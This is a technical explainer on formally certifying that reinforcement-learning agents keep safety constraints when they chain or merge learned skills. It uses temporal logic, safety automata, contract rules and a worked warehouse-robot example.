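# Certifying safety constraints for agents that recombine learned skills

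## Skills, recombination and the question of safety

Reinforcement learning builds controllers by trial and error. An agent, which may be a robot or a program, acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Training a separate controller for every job is slow, so engineers often train a set of smaller behaviours, or skills (open a door, pick up a crate, dock at the charger), and let the agent combine them for jobs it has never practised. This makes the agent's safety harder to establish, because the evidence about each skill comes from the conditions it was trained in, and conditions in a new job may differ. Certifying such an agent means giving a checkable argument, before the new job starts, that the agent will satisfy a stated constraint at every step, under stated assumptions about the skills and the world.

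The problem has grown as robots have become more capable. Quartey's Brown University doctoral dissertation, *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026), describes a gap between capability and assurance. Robots built on large pretrained models can follow open-ended instructions and recognise unfamiliar objects, but their learned policies give only weak guarantees about what will happen and why.

### Decision processes, policies and values

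The standard mathematical setting is the Markov decision process, or MDP, which has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability for each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each step. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an overview in *Communications of the ACM*, illustrates the idea with a delivery drone on a grid. Each cell is a state, and the actions are the four compass directions. In a certain cell, choosing "north" moves the drone one cell north with probability *p*; otherwise, the wind carries it diagonally into a building.

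An episode is one run of the process, from a starting state until the agent reaches a terminal state and the world resets. A policy, written π, gives the probability of taking each action in each state. Its value function measures how much reward the policy can expect from a state *s*:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots\right]$$

Here $r_1, r_2, \dots$ are the rewards at successive steps, and the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The action-value function $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the same sum for an agent that first takes action *a* and follows π from then on. An agent that knows the best attainable *Q* can act well just by picking the action with the highest value in each state.

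Value is an average, so it is poorly suited to ensuring safety. A designer can penalise collisions, and training will tend to make them rarer, but the policy with the highest value may still carry a small risk of collision if taking that risk brings enough reward. According to the *Communications* overview, reinforcement learning offers no safety guarantee during training or in use, and penalising unsafe actions does not create one, even when the agent makes the best decisions its knowledge allows. A constraint that has to hold at every step must therefore be separate from the reward.

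### What a skill is

Most work on reusable behaviours starts from the definition of an option in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999). Roboticists usually call an option a skill. It has three parts. The initiation set contains the states in which the skill may start. The policy chooses actions while the skill runs. The termination condition gives the probability that the skill stops in each state the agent reaches.

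One of their examples is a controller that docks a mobile robot at its battery charger. Its designer might define the policy only for states in which the charger is in sight, and have it stop when the robot docks or leaves those states. The engineer can then leave most of the world out of training, but this also limits what anyone can claim about the skill afterwards. A test of the docking controller covers only starts within sight of the charger, and in practice only those that the testers tried.

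Choosing among skills requires some model of what each one does. In the theory of Sutton and colleagues, the model predicts the state in which the skill will stop and the reward it will collect on the way, with both predictions discounted for the time taken. It leaves out the states in between, which makes planning faster. In a grid of four rooms, with skills for walking to the doorways and the goal in one of them, their planner had a complete and optimal policy after two rounds of calculation. With single-step actions, two rounds left most cells at their arbitrary starting value. But leaving out those states is a serious problem for safety, because a robot can enter a forbidden cell and leave it before the skill stops, and a model of this kind will not include the visit.

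*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability that a whole skill will finish safely from the state in which it starts. In the paper's simulated town, the environment randomly sets a variable at the start of each episode that indicates whether it is school time. During school time, pedestrians stand along the shortest route to the goal. The same drive down the same street can therefore be safe in one episode and unsafe in another, and the agent's position alone is not enough to determine which.

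### Three ways to recombine skills

The simplest way to recombine skills is to run them in sequence. In Sutton and colleagues' definition, the agent follows skill *a* until it stops, then skill *b* until it stops, and the pair counts as a new skill, *ab*. If *a* stops outside the initiation set of *b*, the agent omits *b*. The initiation set is the only check between the two skills, so the sequence does not test any condition the designer left out of that set. Predicting the agent's next action also requires knowing which skill is running as well as the current state, because a skill for picking an object up and a skill for putting it down may choose different actions in the same state.

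A second method merges the value functions of several skills into one behaviour. In *A Boolean Task Algebra for Reinforcement Learning*, Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman (2020) take an agent that can reach the left side or the bottom of a plane and ask it to do both, which means reaching the bottom left corner. Their agent learns an extended value function, which scores every action separately for every goal. It can combine two skills with "or" by taking the larger of their scores, or with "and" by taking the smaller, and act on the result immediately. Ordinary value functions would not work for the corner task because each records only the way to the nearest goal, and the nearest point on the left side may be far from the corner.

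The proof assumes that all the tasks share the same states, actions and deterministic dynamics, and differ only in the rewards at their goals. The result can fail without determinism. *A Goal-Set Characterization of Task Composition in the Boolean Task Algebra* (Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof, 2026) gives a counterexample with random transitions, in which the best behaviour for a set of goals is not necessarily a combination of the best behaviours for each goal. Even with deterministic dynamics, merging skills complicates a safety argument, because the merged policy can head for a goal that neither original skill would have chosen from the same position, through cells that neither would have crossed.

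The third way leaves the skills as they are and has a planner switch between them while the agent runs. In classical planning, each skill has preconditions and effects. Picking up a book might require a free gripper and a book within reach, and its effect is that the robot holds the book. The planner searches for a sequence in which each step's effects satisfy the next step's preconditions. Quartey, Castro and colleagues (2026), in *Jointly Learning Predicates and Actions Enables Zero-Shot Skill Composition*, apply this to learned skills that predict their own effects as they run. The planner proposes a sequence, the robot runs the first skill until its intended effects appear to hold, and the planner then replans. One test is a two-dimensional pushing game in which the robot must use a button to open a barrier before it can move blocks across. They trained one model per short skill and had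 the planner arrange the skills in orders that did not appear in the training demonstrations. The skills predict effects as degrees of confidence, which the system converts to true or false at a threshold, so the planner's information about the world may be wrong.

A language model can take the planner's place. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, describes SayCan, which combines a language model's judgement of which skill is relevant with a learned estimate of whether that skill can succeed from the current state. Both the judgement and the estimate concern completing the task. The thesis *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) points out that the success of a seemingly correct plan also depends on how the robot executes it.

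Sutton and colleagues also let an agent drop a skill before it finishes, as soon as another is expected to earn more reward, and proved that this does not reduce the expected reward. The new skill then starts in whatever state the old one had reached, which may be a state that nobody considered when testing either skill.

### No further training, and too many combinations to test

Researchers call recombination "zero-shot" when it happens without further training. The policies, value functions and termination conditions stay fixed when a new task arrives, and the agent first runs the new combination on the real task, with no practice runs in which to find and correct a bad join between skills. The agent may still search for a plan or take the maximum of two value functions, since neither needs new experience. *Skill Machines* (Nangue Tasse, Jarvis and colleagues, 2022) runs composed skills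 without further training and treats later learning as a separate, optional improvement. Zero-shot recombination rules out the usual repair for an unsafe combination, which is to penalise the violation and train again.

Testing every combination of skills beforehand quickly becomes impractical. With ten skills and repeats allowed, there are 100,000 sequences of length five and ten billion of length ten. At five minutes a run, a single robot would need 347 days of continuous running to try each five-skill sequence once from one starting state. If chance affects the outcome, one run per sequence is not enough. A sequence that breaks the constraint in one run out of a thousand has about a 90% chance of passing a hundred independent tests. A simulator makes it easier to do many runs, but the results apply to the simulator and may not hold for the robot.

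The number of possible conditions grows even faster with merging. One can form $2^{2^n}$ logically distinct conditions from *n* basic facts, such as "at the button" or "in the blue region". That is 256 conditions for three facts and more than four billion for five.

Software agents already present this problem at scale, with "skills" in the looser sense of add-on packages that give an agent new abilities. *When Safe Skills Collide* (2026) examines 1,520 such packages, 651 of which passed inspection individually. Those 651 can form 211,575 pairs and more than 45 million triples. The analysis pools the capabilities of the two packages in each pair and compares them with ten forbidden patterns, without running the packages. For example, a package that reads files and one that sends data over the network may each be acceptable alone but can leak the files together. A match flags a possible risk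 but does not establish that an attack would work. The method is still promising because it gathers facts about each skill once and then uses them to reason about combinations.

### A warehouse robot

The problem for learned skills arises even in a small example. A robot works in a warehouse with a depot D, a loading bay B, a charger H, a yard Y next to the depot, and a corridor of four cells, C1 to C4.

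```
Y --- D -------- B -------- H
      |                     |
      C1 --- C2 --- C3 --- C4
```

The short route from the depot to the charger (D, B, H) takes two moves, and the long route (D, C1, C2, C3, C4, H) takes five. The robot has three skills.

| Skill | What it does | Where it stops | Load when it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch | Brings a chemical drum to the depot | D | One drum |
| Drop | Takes the drum to the yard | Y | None |
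| Recharge | Takes the shortest route to the charger | H | Whatever it had at the start |

The constraint is that the robot must never be in B while carrying a drum. A state here is a cell together with a load, which makes sixteen states for eight cells, and the constraint forbids exactly one of them. (Other constraints depend on earlier events, and need a safety automaton, a small finite-state machine that follows the run, to supply the memory.)

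Real systems use similar states. *MoMaStage* (2026) describes a two-armed mobile robot by the region it occupies and whether each gripper is full, and uses a directed graph to record which skills can follow which. Such a graph shows which sequences of skills are feasible, but the warehouse constraint forbids a feasible one, since a loaded robot is able to drive through the bay. Specifying only where the robot must end up would not enforce the constraint either, because both routes end at H. Quartey's dissertation distinguishes reaching a place while avoiding some region from simply reaching it.

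Suppose that each skill satisfies the constraint under the conditions of its own training. Drop does so because the yard is one move from the depot and the bay is not on the way. Recharge does go through the bay, but its engineers trained and checked it only with no load, and an empty robot is allowed there. Its initiation set does not include this no-load condition, so a planner that checks only the robot's position will treat Recharge as available at D, even when the robot has just finished Fetch and is still carrying the drum.

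The operator wants to call Fetch, Drop and Recharge in whatever order the day's work requires, including orders nobody has tried. Can anyone certify these skills as safe in every order without retraining them?

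## Constraints that must hold at every step of every episode

To prove that the warehouse robot obeys the constraint "never enter the bay with a drum", we need an exact rule for which of its runs break it. The standard rule comes from research on concurrent programs. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, treat a run as an infinite sequence of states and a property as a set of such sequences. A system has the property if every run it can produce is in the set. They extend a run that stops by repeating its last state forever, so the definitions also cover episodes that end.

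### Safety and liveness

A bad prefix is the beginning of a run that has already broken the property, whatever happens next. Kupferman and Vardi (2010), in *Model Checking of Safety Properties*, define it as a finite sequence *x* such that, for every infinite sequence *y*, the run *x* followed by *y* lies outside the property. A safety property is one for which every violating run has a bad prefix. In symbols, for a run σ, its first *i* states $\sigma_i$ and a property *P*:

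$$\sigma \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i\;\, \forall \beta:\;\; \sigma_i\,\beta \notin P$$

The warehouse constraint fits this definition. If the robot picks up a drum at the depot and drives into the bay, the run breaks the constraint at the step when the robot enters, even if it leaves one step later and never returns.

"The robot eventually recharges" is not a safety property, because no finite record can prove a violation. The robot could always go to the charger later. Alpern and Schneider call a property a liveness property when every finite sequence has at least one continuation that satisfies it. They also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "reach the charger without ever taking a drum into the bay" combines the safety property "never take a drum into the bay" with the liveness property "eventually reach the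 charger". A robot that stands still for ever satisfies the safety property, so a safety certificate alone is no evidence that the robot will do any work.

Safety and liveness also need different proofs. To prove safety, one looks for an invariant, which is a set of states that includes the starting state, includes no violations, and cannot be left in any possible step. To prove liveness, one looks for a quantity that keeps decreasing but cannot decrease forever, such as the remaining distance to the charger. Proving an invariant only requires checking single steps, so the proof holds for runs of any length.

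### The constraint in temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL) builds formulas from facts that are true or false at each step, such as "bay" (the robot is in the bay) and "carrying" (it holds a drum). A labelling function derives these facts from the raw state, and a later section covers the errors it can make. The formulas here need only "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "implies" (→) and a few temporal operators.

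| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| **G** *p* | *p* holds now and at every later step |
| **F** *p* | *p* holds now or at some later step |
| **X** *p* | *p* holds at the next step |
| *p* **U** *q* | *q* holds at some step, and *p* holds at every step before it |
| *q* **V** *p* | *p* may fail only after a step at which *q* held |

The warehouse constraint is then

$$\mathbf{G}\,\neg(\text{bay} \wedge \text{carrying})$$

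and the wish that the robot eventually recharge is **F** charger.

Small slips in a formula can turn a safety constraint into something else. Suppose that the robot has no load sensor, and its log contains only the moments when it picks up or puts down a drum. A natural attempt is **G** (pickup → (¬bay **U** putdown)). But "until" includes a promise that the put-down will happen, and Alpern and Schneider use it as their example of a property that is neither safety nor liveness. A robot that held on to its drum for ever would break this formula without ever breaking the warehouse constraint. The operator **V**, which Kupferman and Vardi define as the dual of "until", leaves out the promise:

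$$\mathbf{G}\,\big(\text{pickup} \rightarrow (\text{putdown}\;\mathbf{V}\;\neg\text{bay})\big)$$

After a pickup, the robot may enter the bay only once it has put the drum down.

### The safety automaton and the product with the map

A safety automaton checks a run against this formula one step at a time. The version below assumes the robot starts empty and handles drums only outside the bay. Each row is the automaton's current state, and each entry is its next state.

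| Current state | Pickup | Putdown | In the bay | Anything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | Carrying | Empty | Empty | Empty |
| Carrying | Carrying | Empty | **Violated** | Carrying |
| Violated | Violated | Violated | Violated | Violated |

The last row has no exit because every extension of a bad prefix is also bad.

Pairing the automaton's state with the robot's cell gives a product state, such as (D, carrying). Eight cells and three automaton states make 24 pairs. The pair (B, carrying) never occurs, because the automaton moves to "violated" as soon as a loaded robot enters B. The eight violated pairs can count as one. That leaves fifteen ordinary product states and one violation state.

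Moving from D to B is safe from (D, empty), where it leads to (B, empty), but from (D, carrying) it leads to the violation state. A policy based only on the agent's cell would therefore have to take the long route to the charger even when the agent is empty, while one based on the product state can take the short route whenever the agent has no drum.

Once the product is built, checking a safety property reduces to checking that no run reaches the violation state, as Kupferman and Vardi explain. A graph search can do this, and if the check fails, the search returns a finite run that shows the violation. If the three warehouse skills can run in any order, it soon returns Fetch followed by Recharge. The product can also supply a learner with its constraint. In *Automaton Constrained Q-Learning*, Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi (2025) derive the constraint for each automaton state by negating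 the conditions on the transitions that lead from it to failure. In the warehouse, their method would give "stay out of the bay" in the carrying state and no restriction in the empty one.

Kupferman and Vardi show that an automaton that recognises every bad prefix may be doubly exponential in the length of an LTL formula. For formulas that engineers normally write, they avoid this growth by using an automaton that recognises at least one bad prefix of every violating run. Such an automaton may reach its violation state a step late. This doesn't matter in a proof before deployment, because the search still finds the violating run, but a monitor on a moving robot would raise its alarm late.

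### Guarantees of different strength

Papers on safe reinforcement learning use "safe" for claims that differ greatly in strength. The table lists the common ones, roughly from strongest to weakest.

| Guarantee | What it still permits |
|---|---|
| No violation on any possible run | Nothing, if the model includes every possible run |
| Violation with probability zero | Violating runs that have no chance of occurring |
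| Violation probability at most δ per episode | Violations in a fraction δ of episodes |
| Expected cost at most *d* per episode | Violations whose average cost stays within *d* |
| No violation seen in tests | Any violation that the tests missed |

For a safety property in a finite model, the top two rows are equivalent. A violating run has a finite bad prefix, whose probability is a product of finitely many positive numbers and is therefore positive. The rows can differ for liveness properties. If a door opens half the time, a robot that keeps trying it will get through with probability one, although a run in which it fails forever is possible. The rows can also differ when states are continuous, since the chance that a noisy arm stops at one exact angle may be zero.

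Because of this, a proof of zero violation probability needs only a list of the transitions that can happen, without their likelihoods. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*, calculate how many samples suffice to find them all. If every possible transition has a probability of at least μ, one needs

$$N \ge \frac{1}{\mu}\,\log\frac{2|S|^2|A|}{\delta}$$

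samples of each action in each state to complete the list with probability 1 − δ, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. For sixteen states, four actions, μ = 0.01 and δ = 0.01, this comes to about 1,220 samples per pair, or 78,000 in all. The difficulty is that μ is an assumption. If a wheel slips once in 100,000 moves, the data will probably contain no slip at that point on the map, and the "zero" will be wrong.

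A bound on the probability of a violation can hold for every initial state or only on average. Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, call a policy ε-safe if, from every permitted initial state, it stays safe with probability at least 1 − ε. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use a similar bound but average over a distribution of initial states. A policy that meets a 1% limit on average could still violate the constraint every time from one rare initial state, if that state made up 1% of episodes. This matters for recombined skills because a new order of skills can turn a rare initial state into the usual one. Even a bound that covers every initial state applies to one episode at a time. With a violation probability of 0.001 per episode,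 a robot has a 63% chance of at least one violation in a thousand independent episodes.

Expected cost is the usual form of constraint in a constrained Markov decision process, which adds a cost *c* for each step to the ordinary reward. The policy has to collect as much reward as it can while satisfying

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t\, c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d$$

Suppose each step a robot takes in the bay while carrying a drum has a cost of 1, γ is 1, and the budget *d* is 0.2. A policy that takes a loaded robot through the bay in one episode out of ten, for one step each time, has an expected cost of 0.1. This is under the budget, so the policy satisfies the constraint even though each of those episodes contains a violation.

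Discounting can hide even more violations. With γ = 0.99, a violation at step 200 adds only 0.134 to the total, so a robot that took a drum through the bay at step 200 of every episode would stay within the same budget of 0.2.

An undiscounted budget does imply a probability bound. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) gives the proof that the probability of ever being unsafe is at most the expected number of unsafe steps, so a budget of 0.001 keeps the probability of a violation in any episode to at most 0.001. A small violation probability does not imply a small expected cost. If a loaded robot breaks down in the bay once in a thousand episodes and stays there for 500 steps, its violation probability is only 0.001, but its expected cost is 0.5. If costs are never negative, a budget of zero is as strong as a violation probability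 of zero.

A constraint that applies at every step can still be an average over runs. One formulation in the survey by Wachi and colleagues limits the expected cost separately at each step. If each violation has a cost of 1 and the limit is 0.01, one run in a hundred may be in violation at any given step. These may be different runs each time, so over a hundred steps every run could violate the constraint once. Manganaris and colleagues replace the sum of costs with the lowest safety value in a run, which is negative if the run ever becomes unsafe. This is closer to a hard constraint, but their formal condition sets a lower limit on the expected value of this minimum. If nine runs in ten score +1 and the tenth scores −1, the expected value is 0.8 and the policy passes at their default limit of zero.

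Tests support the weakest claim in the table, though statistics can strengthen it. After *n* independent tests without a violation, one can be 95% confident that the violation probability is below about 3/*n*, which is 1% for 300 tests. This bound applies only to the conditions the tests sampled. A paper may also contain claims of two strengths. Mestres and colleagues prove limits on constraint violation during training and then fly a small drone without collisions, but the flights are only test evidence because, as they state, the practical implementation does not meet some of the theorem's assumptions.

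### What a certificate must state

A certificate must specify the system, the constraint and how strongly it is guaranteed, the assumptions, and the checker, which is a procedure that someone other than the author can use to confirm the argument. Without all four, a reader cannot tell which robot the claim covers or what would refute it.

In the warehouse, suppose the operator wants to run Fetch, Drop and Recharge once, in that order. The system is the three fixed policies and the eight-cell map, with the robot starting empty at the depot. The constraint is that **G** ¬(bay ∧ carrying) holds on every possible run. The assumptions are that each move ends in the intended cell, that Fetch keeps a loaded robot out of the bay, that Drop leaves the drum in the yard, and that the labelling function assigns "bay" and "carrying" correctly. The checker is a program that searches the reachable product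 states for the violation state. If a drum sticks to the gripper in the yard, the assumption about Drop fails, and the robot may then carry the drum through the bay. The certificate would no longer apply, though it would not be false.

Goodall and Belardinelli's main theorem does not list every assumption its guarantee depends on. Their system is a learned policy with a simple backup controller that takes over when necessary. The theorem guarantees ε-safety for *T* steps under three conditions: the backup controller can keep the system inside a known invariant; every start lies in that invariant, which itself lies in the safe region; and the risks allowed at the individual steps add up to ε. At each step, though, the system uses a model learned from data to decide whether the backup could still return it to the invariant, and none of the three conditions covers that model's accuracy. Elsewhere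 the paper makes the guarantee depend on a well-calibrated model and smooth dynamics, and a complete certificate would list both.

### Deadlines, totals and long episodes

Adding a deadline turns a liveness property into a safety property. *Eventually recharge* has no bad prefix, but thirty moves without reaching the charger form a bad prefix for *recharge within thirty moves*. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* counts "reach the target within 30 minutes" as a safety property. With a deadline, the agent can no longer satisfy the constraint by standing still, and the automaton has to count moves, which multiplies the number of product states by about thirty.

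Limits on a running total are also safety properties, provided that the total can only grow. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of an electric car that must not use more energy than its battery holds before it reaches a charger. Once the total passes the limit, nothing later can bring it back. Wachi and colleagues show how to turn such a limit into a check at each step by tracking the remaining budget η. Without discounting, the rule is

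$$\eta_0 = d, \qquad \eta_{t+1} = \eta_t - c(s_t,a_t)$$

and the run violates the constraint when η falls below zero. The remaining budget does the same job as the "carrying" state in the warehouse, since it holds what the policy needs to know about the past. *Sauté RL* (2022) adds it to the state that a learning agent observes. That makes the constraint learnable but does not enforce it, and Wachi and colleagues list the method's safety guarantee as holding only once training has converged.

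Castellano and colleagues use a small example to show why the budget has to be part of the state. An agent can go left, which earns one unit of reward and does one unit of damage, or right, which ends the episode. If the limit is five units of damage in every episode, the best policy goes left five times and then right, so the agent must keep count. If the limit is an average of five, the best policy needs no memory and goes left with probability 5/6 at each step. That policy averages five units of damage but exceeds five in about one episode in three.

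If the total can also go down, as when a car recovers energy downhill, the wording of the limit determines when a violation can be detected. "The total never exceeds the limit" is still a safety property, but a violation of "the total is within the limit on arrival" can't be detected while the car is still driving. A limit on the long-run average sounds like a safety property but is a liveness property, because a long enough period of low costs can make up for any finite stretch of excess. Tracking totals that take arbitrary real values also requires infinitely many automaton states. Rounding each cost up to a multiple of a fixed unit keeps the automaton finite, but it will reject some runs that were within the limit.

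Episodes of unbounded length cause no trouble for an invariant, but they do for probabilities. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* points out that an event with a small probability at every step will happen eventually with probability one, and so its authors often limit the guarantee to a finite horizon such as the mission time or the battery life. Goodall and Belardinelli offer another way out, which is to shrink the permitted risk as the run goes on. They suggest

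$$\epsilon_t = \frac{\epsilon}{(t+1)^2\pi^2}$$

whose sum over infinitely many steps stays below ε. For ε = 0.01, the permitted risk is about one in a thousand at the first step and one in a billion at the thousandth. No realistic number of tests could confirm a figure that small, so the guarantee comes to rest on the assumed shape of the model's errors.

### Constraints that no policy can keep

A constraint can be a safety property even if no policy can satisfy it. Suppose a robot at the depot with a drum must reach the charger within three moves and stay out of the bay while loaded. The route through the bay takes two moves but breaks the bay constraint. Leaving the drum in the yard first makes the trip four moves long, and the corridor takes five. The robot can satisfy either constraint alone, but not both. The combined constraint is still a safety property, because Alpern and Schneider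 show that the intersection of two safety properties is also one.

The robot has not yet produced a bad prefix here, because the definition considers every imaginable sequence of states, including one in which the robot jumps straight to the charger. The run is doomed only because of how the robot can actually move, so finding doomed states requires a model of those movements. For each state and action, Castellano and colleagues calculate the smallest damage budget that a policy could be guaranteed to stay within, assuming the worst possible outcome of the action and the best choices afterwards. If every action in a state needs more than the available budget, no policy can keep the constraint from there. If each broken requirement counts as one unit of damage, the loaded robot with three moves left needs a budget of one, and it has zero. Shields, covered in a later section, use a similar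 calculation to stop an agent before it enters such a state.

An operator who learns this before deployment can extend the deadline to four moves, which leaves exactly one safe plan, or accept a weaker guarantee. The certificate can also exclude the start state by assumption, but then the previous skill must end with the robot either without a drum or with at least four moves left.

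## When a sequence of safe skills is safe

If the warehouse robot runs Recharge right after Fetch, the first move of Recharge takes the robot from (D, carrying) into the bay, which puts it in the violation state. Yet each skill satisfies the constraint when it starts from the states its engineers checked.

The mistake is to treat a skill that is safe from some starting states as safe from all of them. "Recharge is safe" was short for "Recharge is safe from every state with no drum", but Fetch ends in a state with a drum. The same problem occurs with robot arms. *Practice Makes Policies* (2026), which describes arms that learn without human demonstrations, reports that running manipulation skills one after another can cause collisions or unstable contact. Its system adds a 15-centimetre retreat whenever the arm changes from one type of skill to another, which moves the gripper out of a state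 that the next skill was not designed for.

### The contract rule

A contract states where a skill may start, where it may stop, and which constraint it keeps in between. Write $\text{In}_i$ for the entry condition of skill *i* and $\text{Out}_i$ for its exit condition. Both are sets of product states, so they record the load as well as the cell. Every sequence that the planner may run is safe if three conditions hold:

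1. The episode starts in the entry condition of the first skill.
2. From every state in its entry condition, each skill keeps the constraint at every step, and if it stops, it stops in its exit condition.
3. Whenever the planner may run skill *j* straight after skill *i*, $\text{Out}_i \subseteq \text{In}_j$.

The proof is by induction on the position of a skill in the sequence. The first skill starts in its entry condition, by condition 1. Suppose the *k*-th skill starts in its entry condition. By condition 2, it keeps the constraint while it runs and can stop only in its exit condition, which by condition 3 lies inside the entry condition of the next skill. So the next skill also starts in its entry condition. Every step of the episode belongs to some skill in the sequence, so the constraint holds at every step. If a skill never stops, the later ones never start, and the constraint still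 holds.

The argument assumes that nothing changes between one skill and the next. If a worker loads a drum while the robot waits for its next command, the robot may start Recharge outside its entry condition even though every check passed.

For the warehouse, suppose that engineers have verified these contracts:

| Skill | Entry condition | Exit condition |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch | Any cell, empty | (D, carrying) |
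| Drop | (D, carrying) | (Y, empty) |
| Recharge | Any cell, empty | (H, empty) |

For a robot that starts empty, the sequence Fetch, Drop, Recharge passes. Fetch stops in (D, carrying), the only state from which Drop may start, and Drop leaves the robot empty, as Recharge requires. Fetch followed by Recharge fails because (D, carrying) is not in Recharge's entry condition. Of the nine ordered pairs, five pass: Fetch then Drop, Drop then Fetch, Drop then Recharge, Recharge then Fetch, and Recharge twice. The operator can therefore use any sequence built from these five pairs, of any length, without retraining a skill.

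With ten skills, the rule requires ten verifications and at most 100 inclusion checks, one for each ordered pair. Testing would have to cover ten billion sequences of length ten. An eleventh skill adds one verification and at most 21 inclusion checks. The inclusion checks usually take little computation (for two boxes, it is enough to compare their edges). Nearly all the work is in verifying condition 2, which covers every state in the entry condition and every step that follows.

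A plan checker can miss those intermediate steps if it treats a whole skill as one action. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) describes a program that checks a language model's plan before the robot moves. The program computes a symbolic state before and after each action, including the robot's location and what it holds, and tests each state against a list of invariants. If one action stood for the whole of Recharge, the states for Fetch followed by Recharge would be (D, carrying) and (H, carrying). Neither is in the bay, so the invariant would hold at both. The program also checks a guard before each action. A guard such as "start Recharge only when empty" would catch the error, but someone has to know that Recharge needs it.

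### Choosing entry and exit conditions

A sequence that fails the inclusion check may still be safe, because the contracts may be badly chosen. *Agent Priors-guided Policy Learning* (2026) describes the trade-off for skills that have to succeed at a task. If the assumed set of starting states includes states where the skill fails, the planner will call the skill there. A set that is much too small rules out calls that would have worked.

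The largest possible entry condition is not always the best one. Recharge is safe for a loaded robot that starts in C2, C3, C4 or H, because the shortest route from there avoids the bay. But adding those four states to its entry condition also adds (H, carrying) to its exit condition. Recharge followed by Fetch then fails the inclusion check, because the robot must be empty when Fetch starts, even though the pair is safe for a robot that starts empty. The engineers can avoid this by giving Recharge two contracts, one for empty starts and one for loaded starts, and letting the planner use whichever applies.

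Neary, Verginis and colleagues (2021) rule out such partial overlaps in *Verifiable and Compositional Reinforcement Learning Systems* by defining a collection of skills as composable only if each exit condition lies wholly inside or wholly outside each entry condition. The same skills are therefore available next wherever a skill stops within its exit condition. The paper's contracts also attach a minimum probability of success to each skill, which is discussed in the section on chains of skills that can each fail.

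When one skill's exit condition doesn't satisfy the next skill's entry condition, an engineer can put a connecting movement between them. *Task and Skill Planning* (2025) wraps each skill in two motion plans, one that brings the robot to the skill's initiation set and one that takes it out of the termination set, so one skill's termination set doesn't have to overlap the next skill's initiation set. In a safety proof, the connecting movement counts as another skill and needs its own contract. In the warehouse, Drop is such a movement, because it takes the robot from the state where Fetch stops to one where Recharge may start.

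### When the planner may interrupt a skill

The contract rule assumes that each skill runs until it stops on its own. If the planner may interrupt a skill, as in Sutton and colleagues' scheme, the next skill can start in a state that no exit condition covers.

A planner can still be safe if, before every switch, it checks that the current product state is in the new skill's entry condition. The induction holds because the old skill satisfied the constraint until the switch. The planner needs a reliable reading of the state while the robot is moving, and it must let the old skill continue whenever no other skill's entry condition includes the current state.

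If the planner can switch at any moment without that check, the skills need something stronger. Let $R_i$ be the set of all states that skill *i* can pass through, including those where it starts. Every such state could become the start of any skill *j*, so

$$R_i \subseteq \text{In}_j \quad \text{for all } i \text{ and } j$$

Since $R_i$ includes $\text{In}_i$, each entry condition lies inside every other one, so they are all the same set. Every state a skill passes through belongs to this set, so no skill can leave it. The common entry condition is therefore an invariant shared by all the skills. If such an invariant contains no violations, induction on single steps proves that switching between skills is safe at any time and in any order.

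The three warehouse skills have no shared invariant. Fetch ends at (D, carrying), so a shared invariant would have to include that state, and Recharge goes straight from there into the bay. Replacing Recharge with a version that always uses the corridor would not be enough. Suppose the planner interrupts the new Recharge at C4 with a drum on board and calls Drop. The yard is five moves away through the corridor but four through the charger and the bay, so Drop breaks the constraint if it takes the shortest route. Drop's engineers had no reason to check this case, since the skill was only meant to start at the depot.

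*Skill Composition for Legged Robot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a separate component for such switches, called a bridge. A planner can choose a new skill at any moment without knowing the robot's dynamics, and the bridge must bring the robot from its current state to one where that skill can take over. The paper argues that the bridge is a natural place to state and check safety conditions. Under the contract rule, the bridge's entry condition must include every state that any skill can pass through, such as the middle of a stride for a walking robot, so the hardest part of the proof moves into a single component.

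### Assume-guarantee reasoning and circular arguments

The contract rule is a form of assume-guarantee reasoning, a family of proof methods. Its closest ancestor is Hoare logic, which Tony Hoare published in 1969 for ordinary programs. Hoare logic lets us join the proofs of two instructions if the first leaves the program in a state that the second requires. Amir Pnueli and others extended the idea in the 1980s to programs that run at the same time. In 1997, Rajeev Alur and Thomas Henzinger extended it to hybrid systems, which combine continuous motion with discrete switches.

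Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024), in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, give the standard rule for components that run side by side. They write $\langle A\rangle\, C\, \langle G\rangle$ for "component *C* guarantees *G*, assuming *A*". With two components, the rule is

$$\frac{\langle \top\rangle\, C_1\, \langle G_1\rangle \qquad \langle G_1\rangle\, C_2\, \langle \varphi\rangle}{\langle \top\rangle\, C_1 \,\|\, C_2\, \langle \varphi\rangle}$$

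where ⊤ means "no assumption" and ∥ means "running together with". The dependence goes in one direction. $C_1$ assumes nothing, $C_2$ relies only on what $C_1$ guarantees, and the safety property φ follows.

When two components rely on each other, satisfying both of their contracts may not ensure that either guarantee holds. *ScenicProver* (2025), a framework for verifying systems with learned parts, defines a run as satisfying a contract when the assumption implies the guarantee. A run on which the assumption is false therefore satisfies the contract even if the guarantee is also false. If component 1 guarantees *p* assuming *q*, and component 2 guarantees *q* assuming *p*, a run on which *p* and *q* are both false satisfies both contracts.

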